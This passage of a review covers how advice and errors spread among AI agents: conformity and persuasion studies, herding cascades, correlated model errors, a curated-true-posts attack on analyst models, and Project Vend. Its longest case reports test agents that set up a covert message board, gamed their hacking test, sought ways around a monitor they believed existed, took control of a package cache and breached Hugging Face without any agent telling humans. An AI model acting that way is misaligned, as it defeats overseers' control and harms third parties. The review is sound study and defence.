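Models told that they belonged to "Group Blue" followed a wrong blue majority in 16.4% of trials and a wrong green majority in 4.2%. The colours had no bearing on accuracy, so this looks more like siding with one's own group than using evidence. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) tried to separate these two influences, for example by telling a model that the colleagues advising it on how to decorate a room had never seen the room. It concludes that models also conform for social reasons.

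When peers were labelled as AI systems or humans, models followed wrong AI peers 17.4% of the time and wrong human peers 11.8% of the time. The human figure was not reliably different from the rate for unlabelled peers. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) reports that human experts influence models more than other language models do. The two results are compatible if models respond to expertise, since the first study described its humans only as "participants".

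A single dissenter helps people resist a wrong majority more reliably than it helps models. When one of Asch's actors gave the right answer, conformity fell to about 5.5%. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, one right peer among seven left average conformity almost unchanged, at 14.1%. The largest models conformed slightly less, and five of the smaller ones conformed more. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, a dissenter from another group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. But in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, a lone dissenter cut conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%. A designer who adds one honest agent to a pipeline should therefore test whether it helps.

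In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, conformity on MMLU was 22.8% when peers simply stated an answer, 18.6% when they expressed certainty, and 24.9% when they gave a one-line reason. Earlier studies cited by Qu and colleagues found that models followed confident peers more, so the effect of confidence is still unsettled.

### One persuasive adviser

Only one agent reads Dana's bank statements, so her case depends on how much a single adviser can influence a receiver. Hussain and Nielbo found that models that had answered correctly switched to a single peer's wrong answer 11.2% of the time on MMLU, 36.5% on GPQA and 42.5% on SimpleQA. The peer offered no argument, and its effect was between half and two-thirds that of four peers.

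Advisers that argue their case can succeed quickly. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* reports that 82.5% of the belief changes in its smallest model, Llama 3.2-3B, came at the first persuasive message. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models and found that every one could shift another model's decision from rejecting a proposal to approving it.

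*Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tested whether a change of stance lasted through eight unrelated exchanges. In the GPT and Mistral models, changes lasted most often after appeals to authority or evidence. The Llama model changed its stance most often when the adviser used no persuasive tactic. Without the no-tactic condition, the researchers might have credited the tactics with changes that would have happened anyway.

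An adviser can also push a receiver the wrong way. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) paired one peer model with one judge model in many combinations. The judges' opinions usually shifted a lot, but the peer's advice backfired in about 15% of interactions when the task was to recognise sarcasm, 12% for common-sense questions and 7% for judging sentiment. For some pairs the rate exceeded 40%. Within a pair, the model that persuaded better as a peer was usually harder to persuade as a judge. A test of one adviser with one receiver is therefore weak evidence of what will happen when a company replaces either model.

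A model should also consider what an adviser stands to gain. Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025) found that language models have some ability to discount advice from people with a motive to mislead, but that they do this less well in realistic settings. Models may therefore give too much weight to advice from the broker's income agent, whose messages don't mention the broker's fee.

### Why bad advice is hard to filter afterwards

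A pipeline could let the receiving model revise its answers freely and then undo the harmful revisions. Hu, who also worked on the study with Qu, argues in *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) that this is much harder than it sounds. A revision is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so a filter for harmful revisions must be able to tell whether the first answer was right. A model that could do this reliably would have had little need for advice.

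In one of Hu's runs, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice, but it switched its answer after three peers stated the reverse. A filter could have prevented this only if it could determine which way heat flows.

Hu measured how well various signals distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones, using AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Across six model families, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89. They included the model's stated confidence, the probabilities it gave to its possible answers, and its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). One filter caught about 95% of harmful revisions, but only by blocking most of the beneficial ones too.

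A classifier given the models' written reasons for changing their answers scored 0.46, about the same as guessing. An auditor who reads such reasons in a log to find harmful revisions may do no better.

Hu also shifted the models' activations along the direction most closely associated with being right. This changed how often the models revised their answers, but within the practical range, harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together.

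The core of the argument is true by definition, so how much it matters in practice depends on these measurements. The scores are lower bounds, and someone may find a better signal. Hu also counts every move away from a wrong answer as beneficial, although the models in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* often moved from one wrong answer to another.

More importantly, the peers' messages contained no evidence, only the number of peers who disagreed and sometimes their average confidence. The limit would not apply to a filter that could open Dana's bank statements, because it would have information that the receiver lacked. The same goes for a monitor that scores messages for trust. Hu therefore recommends adding information before the receiver revises its answer, for example from an independent verifier. Varying the peers also helps, since a unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as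 many harmful revisions as a mixed one.

### Resisting wrong peers and accepting right ones

Developers can tell a model to trust other models' advice less, but it then rejects good advice too. Hussain and Nielbo measured both effects, using resistance for the rate at which a model keeps a right answer when its peers are wrong, and receptivity for the rate at which it adopts a right answer from its peers after making a mistake. They tested five instructions that require an immediate answer, including one that tells the model to change its mind only for a reason it can name. The results for all five fell close to a single line, with receptivity falling as resistance rose.

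The strongest of the previously published instructions, called Reflection, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Whether that is a good bargain depends on the peers. Let h be the share of cases in which they wrongly contradict a right answer, and b the share in which they rightly contradict a wrong one. The change in accuracy, in percentage points, is

7.9h − 15.3b

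which is positive only if h is more than about 1.9 times b. Reflection therefore helps a receiver only if its advisers contradict it wrongly about twice as often as they contradict it rightly. A lender with advisers that bad would do better to replace them.

Working through the question before answering partly avoided the trade-off. On the MMLU subjects whose answers the models could reliably derive, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6, but on GPQA and SimpleQA it produced the same trade-off as the other methods. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the gains to correct derivations, which give the model evidence that doesn't come from its peers. Dana's recommender can work out that £600 is 30% of £2,000, but it can't discover by reasoning alone that the £2,000 is wrong.

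Other results fit this account. When Qu and colleagues told their small models to think step by step, the rate of harmful revisions when all peers were wrong fell from 63.9% to 36.5%, but the rate of beneficial revisions when all peers were right also fell, from 52.7% to 32.5%. Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning halved conformity, from 13.3% to 6.7%. But the majorities in their experiments were always wrong, so a model that ignored everyone would have had a perfect score.

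Training can also make some models more resistant. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, training against persuasion brought GPT-4o-mini to 98.6% robustness and raised Mistral-7B from 35.7% to 79.3%, but the Llama models stayed below 14% even after training on their own failures.

Receivers could also learn which advisers to trust. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models a history of five past rounds with two peers, one always right and one always wrong. They first trained the models by rewarding correct final answers, but this did not teach them to use the history. The researchers tested this by swapping the peers' roles in the last round, which should have made a model that relied on past performance much less accurate. When the peers showed their reasoning, accuracy changed by at most 5.4 points.

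The trained models depended heavily on their peers' latest responses. When both peers were wrong, one model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 73.0% to 5.4%. The same model trained without peers solved 64.9%.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy splits the task into two steps. The model first sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer. It then receives the profiles, the new question and the peers' new answers, without the history. Even without training, this raised one small model's accuracy on programming problems from 50.0% to 75.7%. Zhou and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for naming the reliable peer. They report that a 4-billion-parameter model using the full method outperformed a 30-billion-parameter model that had no access to the history.

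A peer that is always right is unusually easy to identify, and a lender may wait years to learn whether an approval was sound. Trust based on past performance also creates a new weakness. As in the swapped-roles test, the broker's agent could report incomes honestly for a year and then start inflating them, and a receiver that had learned to trust the agent's record would be most likely to believe the inflated figures.

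Developers can't find out how a model weighs its advisers just by asking it. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to a trust questionnaire with how easily their partners persuaded them and how willing they were to collaborate financially. The correlations ranged from small to strongly negative. *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* (Plebe, 2026) found that simulated decisions, unlike questionnaires, could separate a model's general tendency to trust from its response to a particular situation. It also found that giving models a memory of the task improved their decisions about when to delegate.

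### From quiz questions to pipelines

Soffer and colleagues defend scripted peers by arguing that a model receives only text, so it cannot distinguish a script from a live agent that produces the same words. This is true of a single message, but live agents also answer objections and change their positions. A script cannot reproduce the herding that Hashemi and colleagues observed when each agent's choice affected the next.

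Scripted peers also give wrong answers by design, so these experiments can't be used to estimate how often a lender's own agents will agree on something false. If they did so on 2% of applications, and the agent receiving their advice would have judged all of those correctly alone, a harmful revision rate of 22.8% would produce wrong decisions on about 0.5% of all applications. A rate of 62.9% would produce them on about 1.3%.

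Most of the models in the conformity experiments were small, and many were a year or two old. Newer and more accurate models may keep their correct answers more often. But companies give them harder work, and models conform most on questions near the limit of what they can do.

These experiments use quiz questions with one right answer, so they test only whether a model resists a peer that gives a wrong one. A model could resist every wrong answer and still not notice that the credit agent left out Dana's stay in hospital, or that the summariser changed "do not decide" to "noted".

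The design also works only if the receiver has its own initial answer. Dana's recommender was never given her bank statements, so it has no independent estimate of her income and its harmful revision rate is undefined. It could accept the false £2,000 every time without showing conformity. Measuring the effect of that figure would require a replacement test.

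## Experiments on how bad advice spreads through a whole system

The conformity experiments ended once one model had answered. In a pipeline, the answer goes on to other agents and may come back later as evidence. Suppose the lender's fraud agents share a file that counts how often they have flagged each employer. One mistaken flag against the firm Dana works for makes the next agent check the firm's other employees more closely. That produces more flags, which make the original flag look more justified.

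### A song chart made by 168,480 agents

Hashemi and colleagues built such a loop with song recommendations. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 songs by unknown bands. Some of those people could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The new study used 48 newly generated songs, so that none could have appeared in any model's training data, and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a country and favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, picked four songs and read their lyrics, and could then recommend any of those four but no others.

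For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 17 separate "worlds". In one, 1,440 agents chose without information about the others. In eight worlds with weak influence, each of 720 agents saw how many recommendations every song had received so far in that world. In eight worlds with strong influence, the list was also sorted by that number. The agents acted one at a time and exchanged no messages, but each recommendation raised the count the next agent saw.

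Because each model also chose alone, the researchers could measure how far the counts moved it from its own taste:

divergence = Σ p(song | counts shown) × log [ p(song | counts shown) / p(song | alone) ]

Here p is a song's share of all the recommendations in its world. The sum is zero when the two charts match, and it grows when agents in a world often recommend songs that agents choosing alone seldom recommended. Every model diverged under both kinds of influence. Average divergence was about nine times the Music Lab figure for people when influence was weak, and four times when it was strong.

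The worlds also diverged from each other, although they had the same model, songs and instructions. By the study's figures, about 57% of the recommendations in one strong-influence chart would have to move to different songs to match another such chart, averaged over the 13 models. For two groups of 720 agents that chose alone, the figure was about 7%.

The earliest agents' choices largely determined each world's final chart. In worlds of Google's small Gemma 3 4B with sorted lists, the shares among the first 30 agents predicted the shares among the other 690 with a correlation of 0.998. The model's own preferences predicted the final chart with a correlation of only 0.118. GPT-5's own preferences were a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.815, compared with 0.889 for the early shares.

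In cascade theory, a group can recover if private judgement is strong enough, and people did recover. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds with visible counts, choices were closer to independent taste in the second half than in the first. Among the models, the change went in both directions and averaged close to zero when lists were sorted. Hashemi and colleagues call these runaway cascades, though they note that longer runs might have corrected themselves.

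Several things made the cascades smaller:

- **Unsorted lists.** Sorting by popularity raised divergence in 12 of the 13 models, by 65% on average, so showing the counts in random order helps.
- **A longer shortlist.** Letting each agent read 12 songs instead of four cut average divergence from 1.19 to 0.75, and cut it in every model. The worlds still differed from each other almost as much as before.
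- **More capable models.** With sorted lists, models without built-in reasoning diverged 3.2 times as far as reasoning models. Divergence also fell as scores on a general capability index rose, but with 13 models nobody can separate the effect of reasoning from that of size or training.

Making the models' output less random did not help. Average divergence among the models without reasoning rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75.

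The comparison with people is rough, since people listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics and recommended them. It may also understate how much the models herd relative to people. People tended to choose songs near the top of a list whatever the order, and most of the models did not, so some of the human herding in sorted lists probably came from reluctance to read the whole list.

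A more serious limit for anyone running a loan pipeline is that taste in songs has no right answer. A fraud agent can check an employer against a company register, which might stop a cascade that could not be stopped among songs. But the agent can check only the employers it picks, and later agents may never read an option that early ones ignored, so the shortlist is the part of the experiment that applies best to loans.

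### Misled by true statements

Every count in the song experiment was accurate, yet the agents still ended up far from what they would have chosen alone. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone could deliberately mislead agents with accurate information. The experiment used rumours that had spread on Twitter during six news events, including the Sydney siege and the Germanwings crash. A team of attacking agents selected and arranged true posts so that together they suggested a false explanation. A neutral "analyst" model then read the feed and reported its conclusion about what had happened.

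Analysts using eight proprietary models accepted the false explanation in 74.4% of cases, and those using six open-weight models did so in 70.6%. Rates ranged from 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku to 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and none of the models is newer than 2025. Passing the analysts' reports to a further stage didn't help much. A majority vote of analysts and an AI judge that could read the original posts each still accepted the false explanation more than 60% of the time.

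Reasoning halved conformity in the experiments with scripted peers, but here it made models somewhat more likely to accept the false explanation. A reasoning-trained relative of Qwen2.5-7B accepted it 79.2% of the time, compared with 67.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. Instructions to think step by step added 3 to 5 points in the two models tested. Because the posts are true but selected, a model working through them has nothing to contradict them with, and the extra thinking may just give it more chances to connect them into a story.

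Some of the posts may have been true only in a loose sense, because the attacking agents could reword and generalise, and another attacking agent checked the result for accuracy. The paper's ablations also never show the analysts an ordinary, uncurated feed. The closest test uses a single attacking agent, which succeeded 26.8% of the time on one event, compared with 77.0% for the full team. This suggests that careful selection, rather than the models' readiness to believe the rumour, accounted for most of the attack's success. The comparison doesn't show that a group of readers is easier to mislead than one reader, because only the attackers changed.

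Yang and colleagues describe other failures that arise from harmless parts. An instruction can be split into fragments that are harmless alone but harmful once a later agent's input brings them together. Agents can also uncover a secret by combining several views of a database, each of which an agent is allowed to see. One study they review tested each fragment alone and then all of them together, which is needed to show that the combination caused the harm. The credit agent's silence about Dana's hospital stay is a similar case.

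### Who hears whom

Adding connections between agents gives both errors and corrections more routes to spread. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in groups of five agents built on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5. In each of 120 stories, characters move an object from place to place. No agent sees all the moves, but together they see enough to work out where the object ends up. The agents first judge alone, then read each other's testimony, then discuss it publicly for three rounds.

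When everyone was honest, most of the group named the right location in 72.5% of runs. When one agent that had seen the last move gave a false account of it, the figure fell to 14.2%. Both figures exclude that agent's vote. In about half of the failures, a majority chose the false location, and in the rest the group reached no conclusion.

Most of the damage came when the agents read the testimony, before any discussion. Discussion then reinforced each group's existing leaning, raising correct majorities by 10.8 points in the honest groups and wrong majorities by 15.8 points in the deceived ones. A second agent had also seen the last move and always reported it truthfully. The other agents mentioned the two accounts about equally often, but 70.7% of their statements endorsed the false one and 25.4% the true one.

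Calling all of this gullibility would be harsh. In a third of the stories, which were also the ones where deception did the most harm, the deceiver invented an extra move after the real last one. An honest witness to the real move may be unable to rule out a later one, so both accounts can look true, and a sensible listener who trusts everyone would believe the lie. The best available answer in these stories may have been "unknown".

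In runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers then varied which agents took part. When the deceiver's testimony was left blank, the other four agents found the right place in 93 of 120 runs (77.5%). When the false testimony was included but the deceiver was removed before the discussion began, they found it in about 31%. By the removal test, the testimony's influence on the group's success was about 0.47.

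Three observer agents with no evidence of their own read the finished discussion. They reached a right majority in 32 runs and a wrong one in 18, compared with 31 and 51 for the participants. When the observers joined the discussion, the whole group's wrong majorities fell by 90%, but its right majorities fell too. The observers made the group more cautious without making it better informed. A lender that can refer doubtful cases to a person would probably accept fewer right majorities in exchange for fewer wrong ones, but a lender that treats "unknown" as a refusal would turn away more good applicants.

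Other experiments vary how the agents are connected, arranging them in chains, rings, trees, stars or networks where every agent is connected to every other. Hashemi and colleagues cite an experiment by Han and colleagues in which denser networks of seven agents agreed faster but were at greater risk of agreeing confidently on something false. Yang and colleagues report that the shape of a network changes how far an attack spreads, and that some connections matter much more than others. In a star, the agent at the centre, like Dana's summariser, can block an error or pass it to everyone.

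Yang and colleagues also warn that changing the network's shape usually changes several other things at once, such as which agents share memory and which can act. If a star does better than a chain, it may be because the central agent saw more documents. There is no evidence here that any one shape is best, and designers would do better to test removing particular connections from their existing pipeline.

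### How often models make the same mistakes

Agents can also agree on something false without any connection between them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. In a larger set of 349 models, tested on questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed on legal questions chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

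Random guessing is too low a baseline for how often models should agree on a wrong answer, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Some of the shared errors also aren't really errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer, and traced some of this agreement to flaws in the test. But a vote among models still doesn't protect against the errors they do share. If a payslip's layout leads every model to misread it, the lender gets the wrong income, regardless of why the layout misled them.

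What matters to the lender is how much a second opinion adds. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right about 92% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For two such judges,

P(both wrong) = 0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.048

If the two models' errors were independent, the probability that both are wrong would be 0.0064. In fact, when one is wrong, the other is also wrong in about 60% of cases. A loan officer who consults one of these models can be 92% confident in its answer. Agreement from the second model raises this to about 95%, while agreement from an independent one would raise it to more than 99%.

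Using models from different companies did not make their errors less correlated. The correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one, so adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were wrong more often, and independent advisers are useful only if they are also reasonably accurate. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a harder set of safety questions, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

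*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how one sentence relates to another. They all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and on 29 of those they were all wrong. Their unanimous answers were therefore right 90.9% of the time, whereas those of independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree and counted the human majority as correct, which probably exaggerates the errors. In a test on preferences between responses, the panel was still equivalent to only two independent judges.

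In Kohli's three main tests, the best single model matched or beat the panel. On Colombian law, the best model scored 90.5% and a vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions. These comparisons slightly favour the single model because the researchers picked it after seeing the scores, whereas a lender has to pick its model beforehand.

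An auditor should measure how often the agents fail together before counting their agreement as evidence. Hossain and colleagues recommend doing this on a small set of cases with trusted answers. A single average correlation isn't enough, because errors concentrated in a few of the judges can lower the average while making the majority less reliable. Knowing how often agents fail together doesn't lead to a much better voting rule. Hossain and colleagues' method for choosing a rule picked the plain majority on each of eight outside datasets.

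Shared errors also affect people who go elsewhere for a second decision. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the gap is unfair. But if one lender's model misreads Dana's payslip, the next lender's model may misread it too.

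### Did the interaction cause the failure?

None of the models in these overlap studies exchanged a message, so a log that shows five agents making the same mistake doesn't prove that any of them influenced the others. Experiments on whole systems face the same problem. Yang and colleagues distinguish four parts that interaction can play in a failure:

- **Inherited.** The failure would have been much the same with one agent. Hidden text in a bank statement may fool an income agent whether or not it has colleagues.
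- **Amplified.** One agent could fail this way, but interaction makes the failure likelier, more lasting or more harmful, as when the false £2,000 enters a shared file and affects Dana's later applications.
- **Created by combination.** The failure appears only when agents or steps come together, as with the harmless fragments.
- **Defined only for groups.** Collusion and the rigging of a vote are relations between agents, so a single agent has no equivalent.

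Different kinds of failure call for different comparisons. Suppose an attack gets a pipeline to approve a bad loan in 60 of 100 runs. If a single agent with the same documents and powers also approves the loan in 60 runs, the failure is inherited. If the single agent approves it in only 20, interaction between agents has tripled the risk. If the single agent approves it in 80, dividing the work has reduced the risk. These cases are indistinguishable in a benchmark that reports only the pipeline's result. To study collusion, researchers have to keep the same group of agents and change how they relate, for example by cutting the channel between two of them.

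Most benchmarks don't make these comparisons. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of the 21 that tested inherited or amplified failures, six compared the system with a single agent. Of the 36 that tested failures without a single-agent counterpart, 12 varied the relation they were studying. (Some works tested both kinds.) The attacks in the other works succeeded, so the systems tested do have weaknesses. But those works don't show that using several agents caused the weaknesses or made them worse, so they don't show that a lender would be safer with a single agent.

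Readers also cannot rank the systems by their reported figures. Thirteen of the works calculate an "attack success rate", but they count different events, such as one agent giving way or a whole run going wrong. The 74.4% in *Lying with Truths* and the 14.2% in the experiment by Yan and colleagues are not directly comparable either, because the first counts individual analysts and the second counts group majorities.

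The song and testimony experiments give stronger evidence than most that a change came from what the agents learned from each other. Hashemi and colleagues compared each model's choices in a group with its choices alone, and Yan and colleagues removed the false testimony and ran the group again. But all the agents in a group ran on the same model, so neither experiment shows what happens when a capable model works with a weak one.

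The other large gap is changing membership. In 42 of the 44 benchmarks, the set of agents is fixed before the run starts, and the other two allow only limited creation of new agents under one administrator. A real lender replaces its credit agent, connects a broker's agent and lets an orchestrator create subagents as needed. Benchmarks with fixed membership can't measure how a bad agent gets in, how long the others keep trusting it, or how much influence it still has after someone removes it. The testimony experiment examined the last of these in a small, scripted setting. The deceiver left before the discussion began, and in the final round 197 of the 480 honest agents still endorsed the false location. A lender that disconnects the broker's agent would also have to find the incomes that agent had already reported.

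## Case reports of exchanges between AI systems that people missed

Researchers who plant a false statement in an experiment know what to look for, but in a working system someone has to notice that a result is wrong and then find the exchange that caused it. Case reports describe how people did this or failed to. They show how failures go unnoticed in practice, which experiments with quiz questions can't do. However, the people who write them choose which cases to publish and often have a stake in the lesson readers draw.

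### A thin brief in a staged debate

In *Debugging multi-agent AI*, an engineer at Sentry, which sells monitoring software, describes a small case. The engineer built three agents to assess technical proposals, such as rewriting a program in another language. An Advocate argued for the proposal, a Skeptic argued against it, and a Synthesizer weighed their briefs. The system worked well in testing, but its later analyses kept leaning heavily to one side.

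The engineer traced the problem to the Skeptic's web searches. The Advocate's searches each returned three or four solid data points. The Skeptic's search terms matched the available material less well and returned a single generic result. The Advocate's brief was therefore much better sourced than the Skeptic's, and the Synthesizer gave it more weight, as most readers would.

The software recorded no error in this sequence because the search returned something, every agent finished its turn, and each step in the trace had the status "ok". Ordinary monitoring would have shown that the Skeptic ran for 3.1 seconds and used 2,400 tokens. The engineer found the weak result only by opening the trace and reading what the search tool had returned at each step. Dana's summariser would also receive no error if the credit agent's search found one of her old loans instead of four.

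The engineer noticed the slant because they already had opinions about the proposals. Someone who came to the system for an answer would have had little reason to doubt it. The diagnosis doesn't quite fit the engineer's complaint that the system argued against things it should have supported, because a weak Skeptic ought to have tilted it in favour. Rerunning the Synthesizer with a better-sourced Skeptic's brief would show how much the search result mattered. Sentry's lesson, that companies need to see the full input and output at every handoff, is also an argument for buying its product. The lesson may still be right, but this is a reason not to treat the case as typical.

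### A shop with an AI manager

Advice can also change a decision in a way that looks like an improvement. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by Claudius, an agent built on Claude. In the first phase, customers talked Claudius into discounts and free items, and the shop lost money. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added another agent on the same model, called Seymour Cash, as manager. Cash set sales targets and told Claudius that every financial decision needed its approval. The two agents talked in their own chat channel.

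Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up all the revenue from a sale rather than part of it, as a discount does. Cash refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to go easy on a customer but approved about eight times as many. An auditor who looked only at discounts would have concluded that the manager had solved the problem.

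The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the manager, Cash. The second phase also introduced newer models, better tools and a rule that Claudius must check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic counts that rule among the most effective changes. Nobody ran the same shop without Cash, so the manager's effect on profit is unknown.

Cash was a poor reviewer partly because it had the same blind spots as Claudius. When an employee proposed a contract for a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent objected, and Cash called the price lock "Brilliant!" Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. Without that remark, the log would have shown only that Claudius had made plans for the proposal and that Cash, its manager, had approved it.

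Staff also sometimes found in the morning that the two agents, Cash and Claudius, had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash announced an ultimate final achievement and Claudius confirmed it. Anthropic eventually stopped this with firmer instructions. The exchanges were harmless, but they show that two agents can keep agreeing with each other for hours when nobody is reading.

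### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In the largest case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof. The agents had no permission to advise each other, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. But they all installed software from the same package cache, where an agent could create folders whose names the others could read. This meant they could share information through the cache, although nobody had set it up for communication.

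OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

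The main message board started when one agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a message asking for ideas. The agent was probably right, since an estimated 30% to 40% of the targets could not be broken into through the specified weakness. Three hours after that post, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without breaking into anything, but much of what followed rested on a mistake. From a paper about ExploitGym, they had concluded that another AI model would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its code improperly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had. The agent that started the board passed the false belief to a successor in its notes, and the successor assigned other agents to find ways around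 the check. Hundreds of agents acted on the belief, but their number was not further evidence for it, because the belief came from the same paper.

The agents went to Hugging Face in search of information about scoring. The investigators had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified 97 of them as seeking access to the scoring program or information about it.

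In another case of bad advice, an agent noticed the interval between two waves of machine restarts, predicted when the next would come, and persuaded others to speed up their plans. No restarts came at that time. Advice also occasionally restrained an agent. One agent asked the board whether it should email a researcher to request access to a dataset, and dropped the idea after another objected that this would be social engineering. However, ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did.

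The successor became the board's most important early coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received assignments that led back to it, often through other agents. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be from about 17% to 48%.

An agent could also receive an assignment without being influenced by it. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the busiest hour gave an assignment or an agreed division of labour as one of their reasons for joining. Others may have joined because of a discovery they read about on the board. Measuring the board's influence would require running the same agents without it. The investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the agents.

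### What OpenAI's staff saw beforehand

People at OpenAI had seen agents using message boards weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving each other notes in the package cache in May, and around 26 May an internal team saw one using the resulting board. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to agents that were using the cache both to exchange messages and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports this.

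On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the cache. This time the responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and started a fresh copy of the cache, which removed the old messages. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. By OpenAI's account, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

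OpenAI had repaired the software but hadn't changed the agents' readiness to look for one another. The model behind most of the activity had been trained while the earlier board existed. OpenAI also says that it lets agents delegate work and exchange messages in a fraction of its training samples. One of its researchers suggested to the investigators that this training might explain why agents took up requests from strangers on the board, but the investigators had no mandate to look into it.

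Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. The programmer Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and realised the next day, more than three weeks after the alarm of 27 June, that its agents were responsible. The monitoring tool had detected the activity and the responders had found the message board, but nobody with the authority to stop the agents understood what these findings meant.

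None of the agents told a human about the misconduct, although the investigators later searched the transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

### Reconstructing the exchanges

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 30 July and 16 August. Their two main records were a copy of the board, with 1.2 million entries, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

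The number of entries overstates how much the agents said to each other. About 87% of the entries were fragments of some 5,900 files that agents had split to fit the board's length limit. The investigators could decode 4,489 of these files, but they opened or ran far fewer. There were too many ordinary messages to read carefully, too. One person spending 30 seconds on each of 70,000 messages would need 73 eight-hour days, not counting time for the transcripts.

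The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, only approximate times for the start and end of each agent's run. The timing of actions matters for tracing advice because if an agent began attacking Hugging Face at noon, a message it read at one o'clock can't be the reason. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the correct time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between.

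The investigators checked the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates fell within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the test works best where they do. At one point the data appeared to show an agent using a form of tampering before the message board existed. The investigators think a faulty timestamp is one likely explanation.

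Senders' names were unreliable too, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, but by the end of that day only 19 had done so, in 429 messages. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature. The investigators could usually establish who had written a message only by finding where it was written in a transcript, so the board was of limited use without the transcripts.

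### Why the first sample was not enough

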